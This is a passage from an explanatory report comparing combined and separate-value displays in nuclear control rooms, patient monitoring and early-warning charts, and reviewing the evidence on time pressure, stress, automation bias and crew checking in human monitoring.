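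The same reasoning applies to the saturation meter, which is a status display. It shows that the water is near boiling but leaves the operator to decide whether to add more. Phillips's example of overcooling shows why it would be dangerous to connect the meter to a light marked "loss of coolant: start emergency pumps".

### Official guidance for control rooms

US regulators encourage combined displays but don't prescribe one design. The NRC requires a safety parameter display system that gives operators a concise view of five functions, including control of the nuclear reaction, cooling of the core and the condition of the containment building. The plant chooses which variables to show. Operators get an overview organised by what the plant must do, as in ecological design, but the display doesn't have to include graphics of mass or energy balances.

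The current guidelines for reviewing control-room displays are in the fourth revision of *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026), which NRC staff use to evaluate designs. This revision adds a section on making alarms, displays, procedures and other resources work together to support the crew, but makes only minor changes to the section on information displays.

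The previous (2020) edition of the NRC's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* distinguishes two ways of combining values. An integral format shows only the overall result and suits quick status checks when operators don't need the separate values. A configural format keeps the values visible and arranges them so that their relation stands out. It suits operators who must move quickly between the overall status and specific readings. These are review criteria, not legal requirements, so a plant may depart from them if the reviewers accept its reasons.

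The 2020 edition of the guidelines added material from an NRC study on how interfaces can help staff detect and manage faulty instruments and displays. An earlier NRC technical report, *Advanced Information Systems Design* (2000), had warned that mistakes in processed displays could impair operators' performance and lead them to take wrong actions or omit necessary ones. It also said that research on some aspects of these displays was too limited to support guidance.

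### Matching the design to the judgement

Gallimore, Scott and Nixon (2012) say in *Methods and best practices to map displays to operator decisions* that plant displays often follow the piping drawings because that is quick and easy. They propose starting from the operators' decisions instead. In a refinery unit that turns heavy oil into lighter fuels, operators need only one measurement to know whether they have lost hydrogen, and an alarm can tell them, but they need several measurements together to work out why. The project team divided the unit into sections and picked out the key data for each, such as those with important alarms, which cut about 3,000 data points to 120. Experienced operators then rated how important these were to each decision. Gallimore and colleagues report no test of whether operators performed better as a result, and two of the three work for a company that sells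 control systems.

The evidence for showing separate raw values is strongest for focused tasks and for checking whether a sensor or a calculation has failed. Separate values are also the safest starting point when the right way to combine the readings is unknown or often changes. They are a poor choice in an emergency for a fixed calculation such as the margin to boiling, because a computer can do it faster and more reliably than a busy operator.

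The case for a derived indicator is strongest when the formula is well established, the inputs are reliable and the operator needs the answer quickly. The saturation margin has a well-established formula and is needed quickly, and duplicate sensors can help make its inputs reliable. But if two sensors disagree, the operator knows only that one of them is wrong. A third sensor can show which one, unless the same fault has affected two of them.

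For unfamiliar faults, displays that show how the indicators relate have the best support, particularly while operators are still looking for signs of trouble. The evidence comes mainly from small experiments, and the nuclear simulator test found no clear advantage for faults that had a procedure. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, give similar advice after reviewing 120 articles. They recommend numbers and icons for simple situations with little uncertainty, and graphs that show relationships for complex and uncertain ones. They refined this advice with feedback from practising designers but did not measure how well operators performed with it.

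One screen can combine all three designs. A saturation display could show the margin in large digits above a graph that plots the current temperature and pressure as a point against the boiling curve. In the cancelling example, the margin would stay at 49 °F, but the point would move far down the curve. If the screen also showed each input beside an independent measurement of the same quantity, the operator could spot a stuck pressure sensor that neither the number nor the graph would reveal.

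## Do combined displays help clinicians?

Most patient monitors still show separate raw values. A typical bedside screen has a number for each vital sign, such as heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and scrolling waveforms for some of them. Andrade, Quinlan and colleagues (2020), in *Novel Interface Designs for Patient Monitoring Applications in Critical Care Medicine*, note that this layout has hardly changed in two decades. Nurses and doctors have to work out what the values mean together.

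### One heart rate, several meanings

Christofidis (2015) explains in *Resolving contentious hospital observation chart design decisions using a behavioural experimental approach* that a fall in blood pressure can trigger a reflex that speeds up the heart. A patient who is losing blood may therefore keep a nearly normal pressure for a while, but only because the heart is beating faster. A fast heart rate with high blood pressure suggests another cause, such as pain.

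The shock index combines the two readings by dividing the heart rate by the systolic pressure (the peak blood pressure during each heartbeat, in millimetres of mercury, or mmHg). The patients in this table are invented.

| Heart rate (beats a minute) | Systolic pressure (mmHg) | Shock index | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 120 | 0.63 | Resting normally |
| 98 | 100 | 0.98 | Losing blood |
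| 115 | 165 | 0.70 | In pain |
| 52 | 95 | 0.55 | Fit and asleep |

Suppose the alarms sound when the heart rate goes outside 50–100 or the pressure goes outside 100–160. The patient in pain sets off two alarms and the sleeper sets off one, but the patient who may be bleeding sets off none. That patient's heart rate is fairly high and pressure fairly low, but each is within its range, and only the combination is cause for concern.

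Even combined, the indicators don't settle the diagnosis. A serious infection can produce the same pattern as bleeding, and drugs such as beta blockers can keep a bleeding patient's heart from speeding up. The clinician also needs the patient's temperature, blood tests and history.

### Plotting heart rate against blood pressure

A graph can show these patterns as movement in different directions. Drews and Doig (2014), in *Evaluation of a Configural Vital Signs Display for Intensive Care Unit Nurses*, tested a display with heart rate on the horizontal axis and blood pressure on the vertical. A shape marks the patient's current readings, and its colour shows blood oxygen. One rectangle marks the normal range, and another shows how much the readings have varied in the past hour. Blood loss would move the shape down and to the right, while pain would move it up and to the right. The display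 also includes the current numbers and eight hours of trend lines.

Drews and Doig gave four cases to 42 intensive-care nurses, who had to identify each patient's condition and recommend treatment. Half the nurses used a graphical display and half used a plain numerical one. Those with the graphical display were 30% faster overall, according to Andrade and colleagues. In one case they took half as long as the other group and were up to 1.9 times as accurate.

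| Case | Significantly faster | Significantly more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Early sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection) | No | No |
| Septic shock | Yes | Yes |
| Blood clot in the lung | Yes | Yes |
| Stable patient | Yes | No |

The display had no clear benefit in early sepsis, where noticing a slight change in several readings could matter most. Its success in the other cases may be partly due to its trend lines and record of the past hour, which the numerical display lacked. A fairer test would have given both groups the same history. Drews and Doig had also designed the display.

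### Mixed results from other monitors

Andrade and colleagues reviewed 16 studies of new monitor designs, all tested with the clinicians meant to use them. Twelve found faster detection or response, and ten found better accuracy or treatment. But the benefits usually appeared in only some of the emergencies tested.

| New display | Participants | Result | Problem with the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
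| 30 variables from several devices on one screen | 10 anaesthetists | Faster detection in two of four emergencies | The other group had to switch between four screens |
| Shapes and dials for diagnosing heart failure and shock | 11 anaesthetists | Faster, with fewer errors | Everyone used the numerical display first |
| Circulation drawn as a blood vessel | 20 anaesthetists | Faster detection of poor blood supply to the heart, but not of an allergic reaction | Researchers who recorded the results knew which display each person had |
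| Breathing drawn as a pair of lungs | 19 anaesthetists | Faster detection and treatment in two of five emergencies | The new display was an extra screen |

Only three of the studies of graphical displays found an improvement in every scenario, and none of the three compared the display with a normal patient monitor.

In a second study of the display with shapes and dials, researchers paused a simulation and questioned 12 anaesthetists about the readings and the patient's condition. The anaesthetists knew the readings better with an ordinary monitor in three of four emergencies. They understood the patient's condition better with the graphical display in one emergency, severe fluid loss. This resembles the trade-off that the proximity compatibility principle predicts, but the graphical display worsened knowledge of the readings more consistently than it improved understanding of the patient's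 condition.

A much simpler change also helped. Tappan and colleagues added a triangle beside each number on an ordinary monitor, and its size increased with the software's confidence that the value was changing. With the triangles, 22 anaesthetists noticed changes about 14 seconds sooner on average and missed 11% of them, compared with 19% without the triangles. The triangles didn't combine any vital signs, so some of the benefit of more elaborate displays may also come from making changes easier to notice.

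### Matching a patient to a disease

Clinicians can also compare a patient's whole set of readings with the typical pattern of a disease. Haarbauer's 2001 dissertation tested this with a polygon display like the one J. H. Siegel and colleagues had developed for intensive care. Siegel's system compares 17 measurements with typical stages of sepsis, each of which requires a different treatment.

Haarbauer showed 234 students one "patient" and three "diseases", and asked them which disease best matched the patient. Each student used a polygon, a bar graph and a table of numbers. A third of them saw 17 measurements and another third saw 13. The rest saw 17, but had to ignore four that were irrelevant to each disease.

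| Task | Polygon | Bar graph | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 measurements | 5.2 s, 97% correct | 9.2 s, 95% | 16.9 s, 92% |
| 13 measurements | 4.6 s, 95% | 8.3 s, 92% | 14.0 s, 86% |
| 17, with four irrelevant | 15.5 s, 87% | 19.0 s, 85% | 24.0 s, 84% |

The polygon was best on every task, but the irrelevant measurements roughly tripled the time students took with it. These measurements distorted the outline, so students could no longer match the whole shape.

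Coury and colleagues had earlier found that bar graphs were better than polygons for diagnosis. Haarbauer points out that their bar graphs had grid lines at the exact values separating the diagnoses, while their polygons did not. Their displays also used only four measurements, which produce less distinctive polygons than 17 do.

Haarbauer's result is consistent with the emergent-features account, because the students had to match the outline. But the tasks left out much of what makes diagnosis difficult. The three diseases stayed on the screen, and in the two simpler tasks every patient was a slightly altered copy of one of them. In practice, a doctor has to remember the possible diseases, and the patient may have none of them or two at once.

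### Vital signs as a drawn body

Avatar displays show vital signs as features of a human figure. The anaesthetist David Tscholl and colleagues in Zurich developed one called Visual Patient, in which the body pulses with the heartbeat and changes colour as blood oxygen falls. The viewer can see at a glance whether a vital sign is low, normal or high without reading a number.

*Avatar-based patient monitoring improves information transfer, diagnostic confidence and reduces perceived workload* (2023) tested an intensive-care version of the avatar on computers at several centres. Participants correctly answered an average of 14.1 out of 22 questions about vital signs and equipment attached to the patient with the avatar, and 11.3 with a conventional monitor. With the avatar, the rate of correct answers was only 10% higher for vital signs but more than three times as high for equipment. Much of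 the avatar's advantage therefore came from showing equipment, rather than vital signs, more clearly.

The avatar may be more useful from across a room. In *Avatar-based versus conventional patient monitoring with distant vision*, a 2024 simulation, people looked at the displays from 8 and 16 metres away. The conventional monitor was not better for any vital sign, and the avatar was clearly better at both distances for showing how far a drug had relaxed the patient's muscles.

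These studies mainly tested whether people could report the state of each item, in effect a series of focused tasks. Someone who remembers that the heart rate was high and the blood pressure low has enough information to suspect bleeding, but may not make the connection.

*Using a Wearable-Based Animated Patient Avatar to Improve Patients' Perception* (2026) tested a version of the avatar for wearable sensors with 67 patients at three hospitals. They saw four simulated cases for six seconds each, and those assigned to the avatar detected more abnormal readings. Because the viewers were patients, the study suggests that people can understand the avatar with little training, but it doesn't show that clinicians would give better care with it. Tscholl's group has also conducted much of the research on its own display.

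### Adding up a warning score

An early warning score adds up points given to each vital sign according to how abnormal it is, and staff are meant to call for help when the total is high. Morgan, Williams and Wright published the first such score in Britain in 1997, according to *Monitoring Vital Signs*. Their score used heart rate, systolic pressure, breathing rate, temperature and level of consciousness. Hospitals adopted these scores because patients often have abnormal readings for several hours before a cardiac arrest or death, as *Early warning scores for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients* explains.

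Adding up scores for several vital signs can reveal a problem that separate alarms miss. The UK's National Early Warning Score (NEWS) gives one point for a heart rate of 98 and two for a systolic pressure of 100. The patient who may be bleeding has both readings and so scores three, while the patient in pain and the sleeping patient score two each.

As with the margin to boiling, however, the same total can have very different causes. In NEWS, a patient with a heart rate of 115 and a pressure of 105 scores 3 points (2 + 1), and so does a patient with a heart rate of 48 and a pressure of 95 (1 + 2). The shock index is 1.10 for the first patient and 0.51 for the second. The first could be bleeding, while the second could have a heart-rhythm problem, be taking a drug that slows the heart, or be fit.

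Some emergencies hardly affect vital signs. The commentary *Predicting patient deterioration by nurse intuition* points out that a patient having a heart attack may score below five, the NEWS total that triggers an urgent review. It adds that the score produces many false alarms.

On paper charts, nurses must do the scoring themselves. If a nurse gives the right points for each of eight vital signs 98% of the time, with independent errors, all eight will be right only 85% of the time (0.98⁸). The nurse could also add the points incorrectly.

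Christofidis tested whether writing down the points for each vital sign before adding them would help. People were less accurate when they wrote the points down, although this was expected to spare nurses from keeping a running total in their heads. Each extra entry may have been another chance to write or read a number in the wrong place. Leaving out the rows for these points also saves 144 entries on a full chart. The experiment shows how to make a score easier to calculate, but not whether calculating one helps nurses recognise a deteriorating patient.

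Electronic systems can do the scoring automatically. *Impact of Electronic Versus Paper Vital Sign Observations on Length of Stay* (2018) notes that this may prevent scoring errors, but that earlier studies of the effect on patients had conflicting results.

### Testing paper charts

Horswill, Preece and colleagues designed the Adult Deterioration Detection System (ADDS), a paper chart for Australian hospitals. Each vital sign has its own graph, where nurses record each reading as a dot and coloured bands show how abnormal it is. The points for the warning score are together at the bottom of the chart.

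Preece and colleagues compared two versions of the ADDS chart with four existing charts. Forty-five doctors and nurses and 46 novices each examined 48 sets of patient data, half of which contained one abnormal reading. Both groups were faster and made fewer errors with the ADDS charts.

Christofidis then tested whether clinicians with long experience of another chart would still do better with ADDS. The participants were 101 hospital staff, nearly all nurses. One group made about 1.6 times as many errors with its usual chart as with the better ADDS chart. The other group made about 5.4 times as many with a chart similar to its own. Both groups were also faster with ADDS, although they had only just learned to use it.

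These charts differed in many ways, so the comparisons don't show which features helped. A separate experiment by Christofidis supported three of them: coloured bands, dots instead of written numbers, and keeping the scoring rows together.

The most disputed feature was the separate graphs for heart rate and blood pressure. Many clinicians preferred to plot both on the same graph because of a pattern called the Seagull Sign. A "v" marks the systolic pressure and a dot marks the heart rate, which is normally below it. If the heart rate is higher than the pressure, meaning the shock index is above 1, the dot appears above the "v", like a seagull's droppings flying upwards.

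Christofidis tested the Seagull Sign with 41 nurses, whose hospital taught it, and 113 novices, 65 of whom learned it for the experiment. Each person examined 64 sets of data and reported whether the blood pressure or heart rate was abnormal. They were faster and more accurate with separate graphs than with overlapping ones, whether or not the chart had coloured bands. Even when the analysis included only trained people and cases where the sign could appear, overlapping graphs gave no advantage, and they were still worse on charts with coloured bands.

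However, the experiment tested whether people could find one reading outside its normal range, which requires little combining of indicators. A heart rate of 98 with a blood pressure of 100 would have counted as normal, although together they could be an early sign of blood loss. The results are good evidence for using separate graphs to find an abnormal reading, but not to recognise a dangerous combination.

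Christofidis argues that a chart with a good scoring system doesn't need the Seagull Sign, because almost any readings that produce it also raise the score. This is a reasonable defence of ADDS as a whole, since the score then combines the readings. The argument also fits a comparison Christofidis cites, in which a warning score predicted unplanned admissions to intensive care better than the Seagull Sign did.

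### Why clinicians resisted some redesigns

A display can improve performance in an experiment but get little use in hospitals. In a 1995 study of a commercial anaesthesia machine, 13 trainee anaesthetists detected changes faster and more accurately with a polygon or sliding scales than with numbers. Within a few years, the manufacturer dropped the polygon from its next machine because very few customers used it.

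Habit may have been one reason, but the polygon also had a flaw. To make a healthy patient appear as a regular hexagon, the designers had to draw every vital sign's normal value at the same distance from the centre. A dangerous change in one sign could then be harder to see than a harmless change in another. If one centimetre represented 20 units on every spoke, a dangerous fall in blood oxygen from 98% to 88% would move its corner by half a centimetre, while a usually harmless rise in heart rate from 70 to 90 would move its corner by a full centimetre.

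Siegel's polygon partly avoids this by showing each value in standard deviations from the average for intensive-care patients. This puts the measurements on a common scale, but equally unusual values aren't always equally dangerous.

Clinicians don't always prefer the display they use best. Görges and colleagues asked 16 intensive-care nurses to decide which of two patients needed attention first. The nurses were faster, more accurate and less frustrated with two new displays, but nine of them preferred the conventional equipment. In a similar experiment, 14 of 15 doctors preferred one of the new displays. The researchers didn't ask either group why. Short training may have contributed to such results, since nearly all the studies in Andrade and colleagues' review gave people no more than 45 minutes to learn a new display.

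A new display can also make clinicians miss an emergency. Jungk and colleagues tested an ecological display that combined 35 variables. All the anaesthetists who had only conventional monitors recognised a case of blood loss, but three of those who also had the new display missed it. The researchers then interviewed anaesthetists and redesigned the display. All eight participants in the next test recognised the blood loss, although one missed a leak in the breathing equipment.

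Andrade and colleagues suggest introducing an unfamiliar display alongside the old monitor instead of replacing it. Clinicians could then compare the two, but they may not. In Jungk's first experiment, eight anaesthetists never used the conventional monitor when the new display was available.

### Effects on patients

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulations or recorded data. *Informative graphing of continuous safety variables relative to normal reference limits* (Breder, 2018) reports no definitive evidence that graphical displays affect mortality, although several studies had found that they improved detection of potentially fatal heart problems.

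Based on a five-year trial at Buffalo General Hospital, Siegel and colleagues estimated that their sepsis system could save 4.6% more surgical patients and 14.1% more trauma patients than traditional diagnosis. But this estimate came from the system's developers, and it doesn't show how much the polygon contributed, because the system also included new ways of classifying and treating patients.

Results from hospitals that adopted ADDS are more closely tied to a chart. Christofidis cites an evaluation in which cardiac arrests fell by 45% after a hospital introduced a version of ADDS. *Clinical Utility of an Observation and Response Chart* reports that about 80% of hospital patients who have a cardiac arrest die, so the benefit would be large if the chart caused the fall. In a second evaluation, of a later version, mortality among patients admitted to intensive care fell by 11%. These patients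 were also less severely ill on admission and had shorter stays.

Both evaluations compared periods before and after the change, so other improvements could explain the results. Hospitals often introduce a new chart with staff training and an emergency response team, as Canberra Hospital did with a different chart. The warning score may also have helped by giving nurses a clear rule for when to call a doctor, whether or not the chart made the readings easier to interpret.

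Intensive-care mortality may also have fallen because the new chart led staff to admit patients who were less ill. Suppose that 20 of 100 intensive-care patients die. If staff then admit 12 more patients who would have survived anyway, 20 of 112 die. The death rate falls from 20% to 17.9%, a relative drop of about 11%, although the chart has prevented no deaths. Counting deaths among all the hospital's patients would avoid this problem.

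## What raises or lowers the error rate on the job?

A display that works well in a quiet laboratory may work less well for someone who is short of time, under stress or busy with a second task. Researchers have tested several of these conditions with tasks that required people to combine indicators, but the evidence for the others comes from tasks in which people only had to notice that a single gauge had left its normal range.

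### Time pressure

Coury and Boulette (1992), in *Time Stress and the Processing of Visual Displays*, gave people less and less time to judge from four readings which of four states a system was in.

| | Q from 25 to 51, M from 49 to 75 | Q from 49 to 75, M from 25 to 51 |
|---|---|---|
| B from 0 to 26, H from 74 to 100 | State 1 | State 3 |
| B from 74 to 100, H from 0 to 26 | State 2 | State 4 |

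No single reading is enough to identify the state. A low B rules out states 2 and 4, but choosing between 1 and 3 requires Q or M. That choice is easy when Q is 30 and M is 70. It is harder when one of them falls between 49 and 51, where the ranges overlap, because only the other can then distinguish the two states. If both fall in the overlap, the readings fit two states, and either answer counted as correct.

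Twenty students learned the states by trial and error, ten from a display of numbers and ten from a polygon. They had to get at least 90% of the last 100 training cases right. The next day they judged more cases under time limits of 100%, 50% and 25% of their own average response time in training. The polygon group had been about twice as fast in training, so their limits were shorter.

| Time limit | Numbers | Polygon |
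|---|---|---|
| None (end of training) | 98% correct | 93% correct |
| 100% of usual time | 90% (3.7 seconds) | 81% (1.8 seconds) |
| 50% of usual time | 88% (1.8 seconds) | 80% (0.9 seconds) |
| 25% of usual time | 58% (0.9 seconds) | 73% (0.6 seconds) |

Halving the time made little difference to either group. Cutting it again lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points in the numbers group and seven in the polygon group. However, the polygon group's last limit was less strict than labeled, because 0.6 seconds is about a third of that group's usual time.

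Comparing the groups at equal times in seconds avoids this problem. With about 1.8 seconds, people scored 88% with numbers and 81% with the polygon. With about 0.9 seconds, they scored 58% with numbers and 80% with the polygon. For this task, the polygon therefore became the better display when the time fell below some point between about 1.8 and 0.9 seconds.

The two groups also made errors on different kinds of cases. People who saw numbers did about equally well on clear and borderline cases until the shortest time limit, when their accuracy fell on both. People who saw the polygon made errors mainly on borderline cases under every limit, but still got more than 75% of the clear cases right at the shortest one. A small difference near a boundary is easier to see in digits than in a shape. Without a limit, people spent longer on hard cases, but under any limit they spent about the same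 time on every case.

Even the longest time limit lowered accuracy, although the numbers group had 3.7 seconds to answer and took 2.2 on average. People seem to have hurried more than they needed to. The loss of feedback after training may also have contributed.

Coury and Boulette recommend showing both formats. They note that the sessions with the shortest time limit were short, so people might not have stayed as accurate in longer ones. At that limit, more than half the errors were failures to answer in time. These may be less dangerous than wrong answers if the overseer can look again, but not if the system needs an immediate response.

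### Stress, noise and a second task

In research for the US Army, Pamperin and Wickens tested how stress affects the way people combine sights and sounds. Participants watched rotating arrows and compared two of them, identified by letters and digits that were either spoken or shown on the screen. In another condition, the letters and digits were unrelated to the arrows and required a separate response. To create stress, the researchers sped up both tasks and offered participants a large sum of money that shrank when they performed badly.

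According to Wickens, stress harmed performance more when people had to combine information than when they did two separate tasks, and more with visual presentation than with spoken. People combined information better when part of it was spoken, with or without added stress, although the proximity compatibility principle would favour presenting related information to the same sense. Wickens gives no error rates, so the size of these effects is unclear. The speech only told people which arrows to compare, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would combine a spoken reading with a visual one.

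*The Effects of Stress on Pilot Judgment in a MIDIS Simulator* (Wickens, Stokes and colleagues, 1993) compared ten people making simulated flight decisions under noise, time pressure, financial risk and a second task with ten who worked without these stressors. Across 38 problems, stress made decisions worse and people less confident. It did the most harm on problems that were spatially demanding or required combining instrument readings. The amount of harm depended little on how much a problem required recalling knowledge. Because the experiment applied all four stressors together, it cannot show which mattered most.

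Noise by itself seems to have a smaller effect. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Pilot Performance in Instrument-Based Tasks Under Acute Stress*, exposed some of 91 student pilots to loud noise, then tested each pilot on one of two tasks. One task was to correct the aircraft's attitude using a single instrument. With the usual moving horizon, the stressed pilots answered 24 milliseconds faster than the others, but their error rate was five times as high, though still low (1.35% compared with 0.27%). With a version in which the aircraft symbol moved instead, the difference was not significant.

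In the second task, pilots had to combine two indications to judge a landing approach, one showing whether the aircraft was left or right of its path and the other whether it was above or below. In the easiest version, the stressed pilots were 13% faster. Jiang and colleagues conclude that stress speeds up simple tasks without reducing accuracy, but causes more errors in complex ones. The attitude task is an odd example of a complex task, since people answered it in half a second and were nearly always right.

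Noise and workload can also change which display is best. In Zhang's experiment with a rectangle, a coloured bar and two separate bars, noise of 85 decibels had no overall effect on people's judgements. But it made them more accurate at a simultaneous visual search when they were using the rectangle or the coloured bar, and less accurate when they were using the separate bars. The rectangle had its largest speed advantage when the search was moderately demanding. When the search was harder, the rectangle was reliably faster than only the coloured bar. A display tested on people with nothing else to do may therefore perform better or worse than it would at work.

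### The number of gauges on the screen

*Arousal and performance in a process monitoring task using signal detection theory* (Kim, Rothrock and Laberge, 2015) tested three levels of display density in a simulated refinery. Twenty students watched 32, 64 or 96 gauges for flow, level, pressure and temperature, and clicked a button when one left its normal range. They also played a matching game on a second screen. The researchers removed the colour changes and flashing that normally draw attention to a deviation, so students had to read the gauges to notice one.

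The students' sensitivity to deviations (d′) fell as the number of gauges rose. The number of deviations was the same at every density, so with more gauges the students had to search more places to find them. They were reluctant to report deviations at all three densities, and most reluctant with 32 gauges. The effect on d′ was statistically significant, but the reported statistics don't quite match a design with 20 students in three separate groups, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

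Each gauge had its own normal range, so the study tested a series of focused tasks. It shows that a crowded screen makes single deviations harder to find. Crowding could do more harm in an integration task, because the operator has to find several readings, or it could do less harm if the extra gauges help explain the others.

### Three overview displays

Control rooms often have an overview display that summarises the whole plant. Vargas (2015), in *Evaluating Skill-, Rule-, and Knowledge-based Design*, compared three prototypes with 48 operators from a South African energy and chemical company, who had 13.6 years of experience on average. Each operator used one of them:

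- Calm Water, a straight line that rises or dips where a measurement leaves its normal range
- Heat Map, a grid in which red means high, blue means low and darker shades mean a larger deviation
- Visual Thesaurus, a set of small drawn gauges with a different shape for each kind of measurement

In nine-minute scenarios, operators clicked a button whenever a measurement changed state, while managing a second, unrelated process on another screen. The simulation paused for them to answer questions about the state of the plant.

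| Measure | Calm Water | Heat Map | Visual Thesaurus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviations detected | 35% | 28% | 27% |
| Average response time | 27 s | 29 s | 38 s |
| Score on monitoring part of second task | 58% | 44% | 52% |
| Plant questions, first scenario | 23% | 41% | 37% |
| Plant questions, second scenario | 44% | 39% | 46% |

Operators detected significantly more deviations with Calm Water than with either of the other two displays, and were significantly slower with Visual Thesaurus. But how the displays drew the plant may explain little of the difference. Calm Water also had all its buttons in one area and turned a button's label bold when its measurement deviated, features that designers could add to any display. Every operator also had the same piping diagram on another screen and could respond there instead. Vargas planned to record where operators looked, but the eye tracker failed.

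The questions about the plant came closer to an integration task. One true-or-false question asked whether three areas of the plant had deviated since the start. Vargas reports that only operators with Visual Thesaurus improved between scenarios, but average scores rose more with Calm Water, from 23% to 44%. If the other questions were also true-or-false, guessing would have scored about 50%, so operators understood the state of the plant poorly with all three displays.

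The number of deviations had a larger effect on detection than the choice of display. Operators detected 37% of deviations in the simpler scenarios, which had 24 or 32, and 23% in the more complex ones, which had 47. They therefore caught roughly 9 to 12 deviations in the simpler scenarios and 11 in the complex ones. Operators seem to have been able to deal with a little over one deviation a minute alongside the second task, however many there were.

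The scenarios had the equivalent of 160 to 313 deviations an hour, far more than the roughly 53 an hour that Vargas cites for a plant in serious difficulty. Vargas expects that operators would detect 60–80% at realistic rates, based on an older experiment in which the share of events detected fell from about 90% to 30% as events rose from five to 30 a minute. But the scenarios here had only about three to five a minute, so the older result is a poor guide to how much operators would improve at lower rates.

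### Practice and a failed instrument

Practice can make people faster and more accurate, but it can also make them rely on one source of information. Youmans and Ohlsson (2005), in *Training Produces Suboptimal Adaptation to Redundant Instrument Failure*, had 181 students run a simulated juice factory. The students decided how much liquid to add from two tanks to a third, and had to produce 150 gallons without overheating the mixture. Colours and gauges each showed the temperature of every tank.

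Students practised with either the colours or the gauges, then ran the factory for three rounds with both on the screen. In some groups, one source failed halfway through each round and showed the two supply tanks as cool, whatever their real temperature. The researchers had told everyone to switch to the other source if they had trouble.

| Practised with | Source that failed | Success, round 1 | Success, round 2 | Success, round 3 |
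|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | None | 66% | 76% | 83% |
| Colours | Gauges | 60% | 73% | 70% |
| Colours | Colours | 6% | 16% | 36% |
| Gauges | None | 66% | 62% | 69% |
| Gauges | Colours | 70% | 67% | 70% |
| Gauges | Gauges | 23% | 40% | 50% |

Most students overheated the mixture when the source they had practised with failed, although correct readings were on the same screen. When the unfamiliar source failed instead, they did about as well as when nothing failed.

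Students could have found the fault by combining indicators. The colours and gauges disagreed, so one had to be wrong, and adding liquid that looked cool made the mixture hotter, which showed that it was the colours. But in a second experiment with 36 students, response times didn't rise after the failure, so there was no sign that students stopped to work out the conflict. Those who had practised with the colours that failed instead added less liquid in each new round, which delayed the overheating without solving the problem.

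Feedback helped slowly. Students learned after each round whether they had succeeded, and those with failed colours improved from 6% to 36%. Some of this gain probably came from ordinary practice, since the group with no failure improved too. The experiment didn't test whether practising with both sources, or with simulated failures, would have prevented the problem. But it shows that a duplicate sensor on the display is a weak safeguard if operators have learned to ignore it.

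### Experience

Bellenkes, Wickens and Kramer, in *Visual scanning and pilot expertise*, recorded where 12 novice and 12 expert pilots looked during a simulated flight with changes in heading, altitude and airspeed. The experts controlled altitude and airspeed better, but not heading. They looked at most instruments more briefly and more often, which would keep them more up to date on several readings at once. But their better control may also come from more skilful handling of the aircraft, so the experiment doesn't show how much they gained from combining readings better.

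Experience is less helpful for combinations that rarely occur, such as the high water level with low pressure at Three Mile Island.

### Rare faults and long watches

When an automatic aid is nearly always right, an overseer has little reason to check it against the other indicators. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, distinguish between a first failure in which the aid gives wrong advice and one in which it gives none. An overseer who follows the wrong advice makes a commission error, and one who overlooks a problem because the aid didn't report it makes an omission error.

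Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a basic simulator, half of them with an automatic aid. Students who relied only on the flight instruments responded to far more events than those with the aid. The article also describes pilots who received a false message about an engine fire. Virtually all of them shut the engine down, although they had been reminded of five other indicators to check.

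In a simulator study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (*Automation Bias*, 1998) tried to make some pilots feel more accountable for their performance. This had no significant effect, but pilots who already felt accountable compared the automatic systems with other indicators more often and made fewer errors. They may have been more careful in general, so the result doesn't show that a sense of accountability prevents errors.

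Pilots in this study also tended to "remember" indications they expected but that had not appeared. This is a problem for researchers who ask people afterwards what each indicator showed. Someone who ignored an indicator may sincerely report having seen it, so it is safer to ask during the task.

Long watches may add to the difficulty, but much of the research on them uses a single signal. In *Effects of sensory modality and task duration on performance, workload, and stress* (2004), people spent 40 minutes watching or listening for changes in how long a signal lasted. They became more frustrated and stressed over time. Stress seems to particularly harm people's ability to combine readings, so long watches could harm it too, but a task with one signal can't show whether they do.

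### Working in a crew

A second person should reduce errors if the two check independently. If each overlooked a problem 40% of the time, both would overlook it 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4).

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, found that two-person crews did no better than people working alone. Crews were just as likely to miss events that the automatic aid failed to report and to follow its advice when other indicators contradicted it. One explanation is that both members trusted the same aid, so their errors were not independent. Each may also have assumed that the other was checking.

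Skitka and colleagues also tested training that explained people's tendency to rely too much on automation. It reduced commission errors, where the aid gives wrong advice that a trained person can check, but not omission errors, where no warning appears to prompt a check. These results concern reliance on automatic aids. A crew might do better when its members have different displays or separate duties.

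### Comparing the conditions

In the table, "single-indicator" marks evidence from tasks in which people could judge each signal or gauge on its own.

| Condition | Effect | Size | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit cut from half to a quarter of usual time | More errors | Accuracy fell from 88% to 58% with numbers and from 80% to 73% with a polygon | Moderate: one controlled experiment with 20 students |
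| Several stressors together | Worse decisions, especially when combining readings | Unclear | Moderate: two experiments agree on the direction |
| Loud noise alone | Mixed | Errors rose from 0.27% to 1.35% in one task | Weak: the rise came from a task with one instrument |
| More gauges on the screen | Lower d′ | Unclear | Weak: 20 students, single-indicator |
| More deviations in the same time | Smaller share detected | From 37% to 23% | Moderate: 48 operators at an unrealistic pace, single-indicator |
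| Choice of overview display | Some designs better | 27% to 35% detected | Weak: the buttons also differed, single-indicator |
| Failure of the instrument used in practice | Far fewer successes | 6% instead of 60%, or 23% instead of 70% | Strong for students in a simulation, untested with professionals |
| Feedback after each failure | Slow improvement | From 6% to 36%, or from 23% to 50%, over three rounds | Moderate: ordinary practice explains part of the gain |
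| Experience | Faster scanning and better control | Unclear | Weak: no direct measure of combining |
| Rare failure of a trusted aid | More errors | Virtually all pilots acted on a false fire message | Moderate: similar results with students and pilots |
| Long watch | More stress and frustration | Unclear | Weak: single-indicator |
| Second crew member | No clear benefit | About the same error rate as one person | Moderate: limited to errors in using automatic aids |
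| Training about over-reliance | Fewer commission errors, no change in omissions | Unclear | Weak: one experiment |

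## Do the same errors appear when people oversee AI agents?

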